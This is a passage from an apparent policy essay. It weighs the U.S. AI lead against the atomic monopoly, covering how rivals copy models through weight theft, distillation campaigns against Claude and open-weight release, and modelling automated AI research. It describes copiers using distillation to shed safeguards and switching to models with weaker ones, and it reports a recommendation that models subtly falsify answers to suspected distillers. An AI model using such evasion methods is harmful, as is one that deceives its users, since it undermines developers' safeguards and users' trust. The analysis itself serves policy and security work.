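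Four months is probably too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses outside data to put the gap at four to eight months. AISI also measured the gap in hacking skills directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

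AISI regards this gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have four to seven months to fix their systems before attackers can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. This period is shorter than one government's lead over another would be, because it ends as soon as one developer publishes such a model's weights.

### What the scores miss

All these estimates measure the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. What matters for bargaining is how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate. If the leader is improving faster, the follower will need longer than the estimated gap.

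scaling01 estimated the forward gap too, using Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On the current trend, Chinese models would match it in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This is a forecast, and Soviet physicists showed how badly such forecasts can go. It also depends on guesses about how much AI will speed up AI research in each country. But it suggests that the usual figure of four to eight months may understate how long a new American capability stays American.

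Unreleased models are another reason to think the American lead is longer than Epoch AI's scores suggest, because Epoch AI can only score models that have enough public test results. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller version of it, did not go on general sale until June. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, but American companies have had more reason to do so, including safety testing and possible government restrictions.

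A benchmark also tests one copy of a model, while a country checking all its software for flaws would need to run many copies. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power. Brookings attributes such shortages to a lack of capital as well as export controls. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run ten times as many copies would still be ahead, and the chip figures suggest that the United States could.

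Finally, the lead varies widely between tasks, which a single number doesn't show. Kimi K3 took first place in a contest that ranks models on building web pages, but it got only about 39 per cent on the hardest mathematics problems in Epoch AI's collection, while some American models got close to 90, according to The Decoder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was also well behind the newest American models on hacking. A government planning to offer defensive AI services should care most about its lead in finding software flaws, which may be quite different from its overall lead.

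A lead of a few months can also matter more in AI than its length suggests, because AI capabilities are growing faster than the bomb's did between 1945 and 1949. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, a model five months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival can, and a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long.

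### Months against treaties

Governments have rarely agreed on arms control quickly, and setting up inspections takes longer still.

| Agreement | Start of the process | Months to signature | Further months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the IAEA | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | 35 | 9 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Talks, October 1958 | 57 | 2 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American draft, August 1965 | 35 | 20 |
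| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) | Talks, November 1981 | 72 | 6 |
| START I | Talks, June 1982 | 109 | 40 |
| New START | Agreement to negotiate, April 2009 | 12 | 10 |

The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, slightly longer than the 44 months the IAEA took, and the IAEA did not approve its first safeguards rules until 1961. All of these agreements took longer than an AI lead of nine months, or even scaling01's figure of eleven. MIRI's draft treaty would give countries 120 days just to make their first list of chips, and on Zhang's estimate, a Chinese developer could match today's best American model within that time.

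The quickest agreements had special advantages. In July 1963 the final round of talks on the test ban took less than two weeks, but that treaty needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect most forbidden tests from outside. New START took 22 months in all, but it replaced a treaty under which American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for years.

One could object that the United States does not have to finish negotiating before rivals match any one capability. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the country has led for years even though it holds each new capability exclusively for only months. The atomic lead also continued in a sense after 1949. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage design until November 1955. A country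 that keeps renewing its lead could negotiate for several years and always have something new to offer.

But a renewed lead is a weaker bargaining position than one long monopoly. If Stalin refused the American plan, he faced years of enormous expense before he had a bomb. A Chinese government that turned down an American offer of defensive tools could expect its own companies to build similar ones within a year, and might get them free from an open-weight release. The American negotiators would also need to know that they would still be ahead by the next round of talks, and the events of July 2026 showed how quickly that confidence can disappear.

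So a leader only months ahead would have to do the slow work in advance. It could draft the agreement, train inspectors and test the monitoring equipment before it had the capability it meant to bargain with, leaving only the final political decision to make during the lead. The Americans and Russians had already done most of that work when they began negotiating New START.

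## How a lead is copied: spies, stolen weights, distillation and open release

A country that is behind can save time by copying the leader's work. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed about four years to build one. A rival in AI can copy much more than a design, sometimes within days.

### What the atomic spies saved

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the United States in 1943 with a group of British scientists to work on uranium enrichment. A year later he moved to Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. He gave the Soviet Union secrets about those designs during and shortly after the war, and also passed on details of the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists gave the Soviet Union secrets too, including Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada. An article from the Federation of American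 Scientists suggests that perhaps ten more were never publicly named. Some of them may have wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb so that the United States would not be the only country with it.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union are fairly modest. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs, and the Nuclear Museum gives one to two years. FAS estimates that all the scientists who spied saved about two years. The monopoly lasted 49 months. If the wider range for Fuchs is right, it would have lasted 55 to 73 months without him, so he shortened it by roughly a ninth to a third.

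The people who made these estimates had to choose between rival Soviet accounts. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed that the Soviet success was due to their information. The physicists were furious and published the secret record to show how much they had done themselves. They agreed that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they still had many questions to answer. Georgy Flerov, who had worked on the first Soviet bomb, said the intelligence saved a year or two at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He pointed out that Soviet workers still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium.

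Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact by the autumn of 1945, but the first Soviet reactor for producing plutonium did not start up until June 1948. Until then, a better description of the bomb would not have helped much. In 1946, Acheson's committee worried that explaining its plan might save a rival up to a year, but spies had probably already saved the Soviet Union about that much.

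A leader in a technology race may speed up after discovering that its work has been copied. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but concludes that the case definitely influenced his next order.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy that works as well as the original. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief still needs chips, and software to run the model efficiently. The weights don't include the data and methods that the developer will use to train the next model. But a government that already had the chips and engineers could probably get a stolen model working within days or weeks.

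*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the standard way to describe a developer's protection. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could stop. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 should stop a capable state that has made the theft one of its top priorities.

AI companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to guess. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, but expected companies to confine weights to data centres. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard, but did not design it to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a task force is still developing prototypes to turn level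 5 into a standard that companies could adopt. So it is unlikely that any company has reached level 5, and a state that tried hard enough could probably steal a frontier model.

American accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 were mainly about distillation. Perhaps nobody has stolen a leading model's weights, or a theft has gone unnoticed. A company that can train its own model on a leading model's answers also has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

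### Distillation through paid access

Distillation requires many questions and answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about using distillation to copy a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but Chinese companies have reached them through intermediaries that use false accounts.

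The copier gets a model that is better at the tasks it asked about, and sometimes at others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. The copier also needs a good model of its own to start from and enough chips to train it.

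Distillation can quickly follow a new release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax was already copying Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

That was one of three campaigns that Anthropic made public in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. By September its figures were much higher:

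| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These periods differ in length, and the figures include only what Anthropic detected. Alibaba's total is more than five times the June figure, although the two periods overlap. Either Anthropic missed a lot of the traffic at first, or Alibaba did most of its copying after the letter to the senators.

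The US government supported the accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued an advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

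### How the accused replied, and how good the evidence is

Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, joked that his company must have set a Guinness world record. By his dates, Fable 5 came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had about 15 days to copy Fable 5 and build Kimi K3 (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The six companies in the September advisory did not immediately answer reporters' questions (Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*).

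In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September it called distillation a neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss AI risks with the US government (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

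The evidence that Chinese companies distilled Claude on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, was analysing surveillance footage, so Moonshot had exposed Chinese security data to an American company. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

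The case that Moonshot copied Fable 5 is weaker. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who noted the lack of evidence, some of whom pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. Xia's timing argument makes it unlikely that Kimi K3 got most of its ability from Fable 5, even if Moonshot had access from June. Moonshot could still have copied some of it, because a developer can add distilled answers late in training. Anthropic's September account of distillation mentions an attempt by Zhipu, not Moonshot, to copy Fable 5's hacking skills.

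The September advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to August and September 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

It is much harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies say distillation greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. But the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model improved, because a company could have collected millions of answers that added little to its own data.

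### Making distillation harder

A distillation campaign large enough to be useful is hard to hide. At its peak, Alibaba was making nearly 3 million exchanges a day through about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic looks for coordinated activity and tries to identify the organisation behind it, since banning one account at a time achieves little. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another group. Anthropic also asks suspicious users to prove their identity, and Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training.

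These measures work better if other companies adopt them too. Zhipu gave up on copying Fable 5's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards hindered it. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access is probably the most reliable defence, but it keeps the model from most of the people who could use it to protect themselves.

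### Open weights

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets everything a thief would get, legally and often within hours. Much like a thief, they don't get chips, and they usually don't get the training data or all of the methods. They have to wait until someone publishes a model as good as the closed one they want to match, but open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

Publishing a model's weights also spreads any abilities it gained through distillation. If a Chinese company trains a model on Claude's answers and then publishes the weights, some of Claude's ability becomes available to everyone, including people that neither the US nor the Chinese government would want to have it.

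AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI cannot have anything like the nuclear export system, which works because its members control materials that others cannot get without them. Models and technical knowledge, by contrast, can be copied indefinitely. Controls on chips would also matter less if open-weight models became good enough for most business and military purposes, because states would need fewer of the most advanced chips. This is a good argument against trying to keep AI from spreading at all, but it is less convincing against trying only to slow the spread of the strongest models, since a delay of a few months can matter if defenders use it.

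### People and ideas

The nearest equivalent to what Fuchs stole is a training method. Whoever learns it still has to get chips and data and train a model, which can take months. But a method can improve several generations of models, so it may be worth more than one model's weights.

Methods are also harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways a company could lose such knowledge. An outsider might learn a method from just a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. People also take what they know to new jobs, and a government cannot easily tell a valuable secret from an engineer's ordinary experience.

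They mainly recommend dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of an important method. Groves wanted to run the Manhattan Project this way, but Oppenheimer held regular meetings at Los Alamos where scientists discussed the whole project, because he thought this would help them solve problems faster. Fuchs worked there and could learn about much more than his own calculations.

### How long a copy stays useful

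The first Soviet atomic bomb ended the American monopoly even though its design closely followed that of the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier. As AI Frontiers observes, even the crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how good it is.

Suppose someone had stolen GPT-5's weights on the day OpenAI released the model in August 2025. Within three and a half months, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored clearly higher on Epoch AI's scale. In April 2026, less than nine months after the theft, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher than GPT-5. By then, the stolen model would have given the thief no advantage over people who could download Kimi K2.6 for free.

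Using a stolen model widely also takes a lot of chips. Zhipu had good models of its own in February 2026 but had to appeal for help because it was short of computing power (Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*). Stealing a better model would not have fixed that shortage. A state that relied on theft would need to steal again every few months, and its rival could use chip controls to limit how many people or military units benefited from the stolen models.

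This helps a leader less when the copier wants to act quickly. An attacker with a small cluster could use the stolen model to find software flaws and exploit them before the flaws were patched or the model went out of date. A thief could also use the model to produce training data for its own next model, so some of the benefit would last.

A leader therefore cannot count on keeping a model to itself, even during the months when nobody else could have built it. A rival that expects to copy the model has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for access. The leader would do better to offer something the rival would have to keep getting from it, such as computing power or newly discovered software flaws and their fixes.

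### What secrecy costs

Better security would slow copying, but it takes time and hinders research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation. A company that began this work only after pulling ahead would probably lose its lead before finishing.

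Secrecy also makes it harder to share defensive AI services. If a leader lets a foreign hospital or power company use its best model to find security flaws, a rival could train its own model on the answers. The American security agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A foreign government that knew about this recommendation would have good reason to wonder whether the model's security advice was sound.

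Klyman and Piliero offer a more hopeful precedent, writing that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each country was safer if the other's weapons had good locks, and a lock does not help anyone build a better bomb. An AI model that finds software flaws is harder to share safely, because its user can exploit the flaws as well as fix them.

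A leader could keep the model and share only the repairs. A finished repair would teach a rival much less about the model than unlimited access would, and the rival's engineers could check the code before installing it. This would work well for software that both countries use. To get repairs for its own secret systems, a rival would first have to show the leader their code, and few governments would agree to that.

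## Whether an AI lead grows by itself

A leader that gives away only finished repairs keeps its model and can use it for AI research, whereas an atomic bomb could not help design a better one. If an AI model can do much of the work of building its successor, the country with the best model might pull further ahead without adding chips or researchers. AI was already speeding up research at the leading American companies in 2026, though probably not by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips and people.

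### The nuclear lead after 1949

The United States stayed ahead in nuclear weapons after 1949, but it had to pay for every improvement. It built more reactors and enrichment plants, and its engineers designed weapons that needed less plutonium or fitted into smaller aircraft. By 1959 the world had 10,000 or more nuclear weapons, most of them American. Stockpiling weapons did not make it easier to build plants or design better weapons, and the Soviet Union could follow by paying for its own plants and engineers.

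Hydrogen bombs are a partial exception, because each one uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion reaction, so a country has to master atomic bombs first. Yet the American lead in two-stage hydrogen bombs, from November 1952 to November 1955, lasted just under 37 months, compared with 49 for the atomic bomb.

The American lead in usable hydrogen bombs was shorter still. The 1952 device was a refrigerated apparatus weighing more than 70 tonnes, and the United States first tested a design light enough for an aircraft in March 1954. Less than 21 months later, in November 1955, the Soviet Union dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. It had also tested a simpler bomb in August 1953 that got part of its energy from fusion. Building the atomic bomb first did not help the United States keep a longer lead in hydrogen bombs.

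### A simple model of AI doing AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a group that includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use an equation that economists developed to describe innovation in general:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

- *A* is the quality of AI software, and *dA/dt* is how fast it improves.
- *E* is research effort, measured as an equivalent number of human researchers.
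- *λ* (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- *β* (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more effort each further percentage of improvement takes.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A^(λ−β)*. Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, *r = λ/β*, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

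In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) define *r* as the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. They imagine that fully automated research first doubles the quality of AI software in a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows but AI still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If doubling times kept shrinking like that, the equation would give infinite ability in less than three months, so some physical limit would have to stop the doublings first.

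Eth and Davidson took their estimates of *r* mainly from Epoch AI. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but two of the three ranges reached well below 1.

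Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that software now doubles in quality every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months and nine doublings, software would be 512 times as good and improving more than ten times as fast as today. At today's pace, it would improve only about 14-fold in that time.

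I would not put much weight on the 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, *r* would fall just below 1 and progress would not accelerate, although refitting the data would probably change β too. The data are also limited. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in each field. Computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some of the apparent gains from better software may have come from more chips.

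### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing one company's chips might spend much of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 for evidence of this bottleneck. If a company can make up for scarce computing power with more researchers, automated research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the supply of chips limits how fast the research can go.

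Their data supported both answers. The basic model implied that researchers could replace computing power, but a second version, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, implied that they could not. The answer therefore depends mainly on how much developers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Developers already predict some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think these predictions could improve. More efficient algorithms would not be enough by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

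Some improvements also help only in large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case, *C = min(A, T) × T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms raise capability until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at *T²* until the developer gets more chips, however much its AI researchers improve the algorithms.

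Tasks that only people can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes software that lets a company run more AI researchers from software that lets each of them do more kinds of work. If people still have to do some of the many tasks research needs, running more AI researchers helps less and less.

### What an eight-month lag is worth

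A leader's advantage can grow even if its rival stays the same number of months behind. If ability doubles every *d* months and the rival is always eight months behind, the leader is *2^(8/d)* times as capable:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with an eight-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.6 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 times | 8 months |
| 4 months | 4 times | 2.7 months |
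| 1 month | 256 times | 20 days |

The lag can also lengthen if the leader improves faster than the rival. Suppose the leader doubles its ability every four months and the rival every six, and the leader starts two doublings ahead. The rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's current level. A year later, the leader is three doublings ahead, and the rival needs 18 months to catch up to the leader's level at that point.

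If returns fall, the advantage shrinks again. In Eth and Davidson's example with *r* at 0.7, a leader that automated its research eight months before its rival would be about 20 times as capable when the rival began, but only twice as capable about 20 months later. A country that wanted to use such a lead would have to do so early.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that AI may write longer code for the same job, or a lot of code that would not have been worth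 a person's time to write.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was four times as much. A separate survey by METR (2026) asked technical workers several questions about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and Cunningham and colleagues put the results at 1.4 to 2 times. But in an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them faster. Although those tools were far weaker than today's, the mistake is a reason to distrust surveys like these.

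Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks, one of which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 chose better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that newer models are improving, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's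 researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly.

The companies are also giving AI longer pieces of work. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

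When researchers work four times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because they still have to share the same chips. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by well under a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of researchers' work would be enough. METR guesses that it would take about a 3.5-fold speed-up, which it thinks companies could reach within a year or so.

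Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback loop could already sustain itself with a fixed number of people and chips. In their data, making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points of capability on Epoch AI's index. They assumed that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain must therefore raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by about 15 per cent per point.

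Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research effort had quadrupled over those 16 points, as the staff survey might suggest, it would have grown by about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold increase over the same 16 points.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast software efficiency improves. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop would already pass. However, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's output, which is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

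Finished models' scores have been rising somewhat faster. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own analysis, which found that its models improved by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. Dating the change to Opus 4.6 instead raises the later rate to 67.4 points a year. The rate is this sensitive to the chosen date because it depends mostly on one model, Mythos Preview.

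### What helps the followers

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against dropping safety rules to win the AI race first and fix the problems later. He uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the belief that a short period of faster progress can produce a lasting technological lead. By early 2025 the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and had attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in a year, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet the gap in scores between the two countries' best models had fallen from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent in thirteen months.

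Abiri attributes this partly to openness. Developers openly released about two-thirds of 2023's new foundation models, and researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Progress also makes catching up cheaper. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

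Percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead, and Abiri's figures end before AI was doing much research. But later evidence supports the same conclusion. While Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent, the best Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones. If automated research were already making the American lead compound strongly, the Chinese lag should have grown by the summer of 2026, but Kimi K3 appeared that summer less than five months behind. The American companies' best internal models could still be further ahead than their released products.

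A follower can also automate its research, using its own models, copied ones or open-weight ones, and would then get much the same acceleration as the leader some months later. The leader may also run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. AI might produce a burst of such gains and then stall, giving others time to catch up. Training runs can also last three months or more, and the leader has to wait for them to finish however good its new ideas are.

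A shortage of chips would slow the leader's acceleration but might preserve its lead. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A rival with a fifth of the chips could run only a fifth as many. Better models also bring in money for more chips, so the leader's gains can compound even if AI does no research, though more slowly. Local opposition to data centres can interrupt this growth, and at least 20 American projects fell through in the first three months of 2026.

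### How a growing lead would change the bargain

A leader whose advantage was growing could put more of its chips and staff into defence, or slow down, without losing first place. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

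But a leader that gains ability does not necessarily gain time. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in largely digital areas such as hacking. In biology, AI might speed up the design of a virus and of a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is likely to come first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. A leader might therefore get far ahead at repairing code but barely ahead at building sensors or persuading another government to admit inspectors.

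A growing lead also gives a rival a reason to act early. Suppose again that two countries are competing for a prize worth 100, and that each loses 10 if there is a contest. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. The rival can expect 30 from a contest today but nothing from one next year. By then the leader would demand at least 80, leaving the rival no more than 20. Unless the rival trusts the leader to honour a better deal made today, it does better to force a contest now.

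Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, but a rival that feared falling permanently behind in AI might consider sabotage for the same reason.

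The faster AI ability grows, the more the leader has to lose by sharing. Giving a rival one month of progress reduces the leader's advantage by about 6 per cent if ability doubles every year, but by half if it doubles every month. Sharing a model that can do AI research would be especially damaging to the leader, because the rival could use it to speed up all its later work.

A promise to share later would not reassure a rival that expected to be much weaker by then. The leader would have to hand over something at the start that it could not take back, such as repairs installed in the rival's networks or chips in its data centres. The 1946 plan to spread the Authority's plants among countries served a similar purpose.

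## Leads owned by companies rather than states

Truman's government owned the atomic plants it offered to an international authority. A president who wanted to use today's AI lead in negotiations would need the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, which have investors and foreign customers to consider. During 2026 the US government was fairly good at stopping these companies from releasing models, but less successful at getting a company to supply a model on terms the company disliked.

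### Government ownership in 1946

Private companies did much of the work of the Manhattan Project. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plant and everything it made.

Congress made this arrangement permanent in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the bomb material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons. The Act also restricted information about making and using bomb material, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone.

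The Act left room for a deal with the Soviet Union, because any later treaty would override it. But it forbade the government to share information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. This cut off even Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Government ownership allowed Truman to offer a deal, but he needed Congress to carry it out.

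### What a president cannot promise

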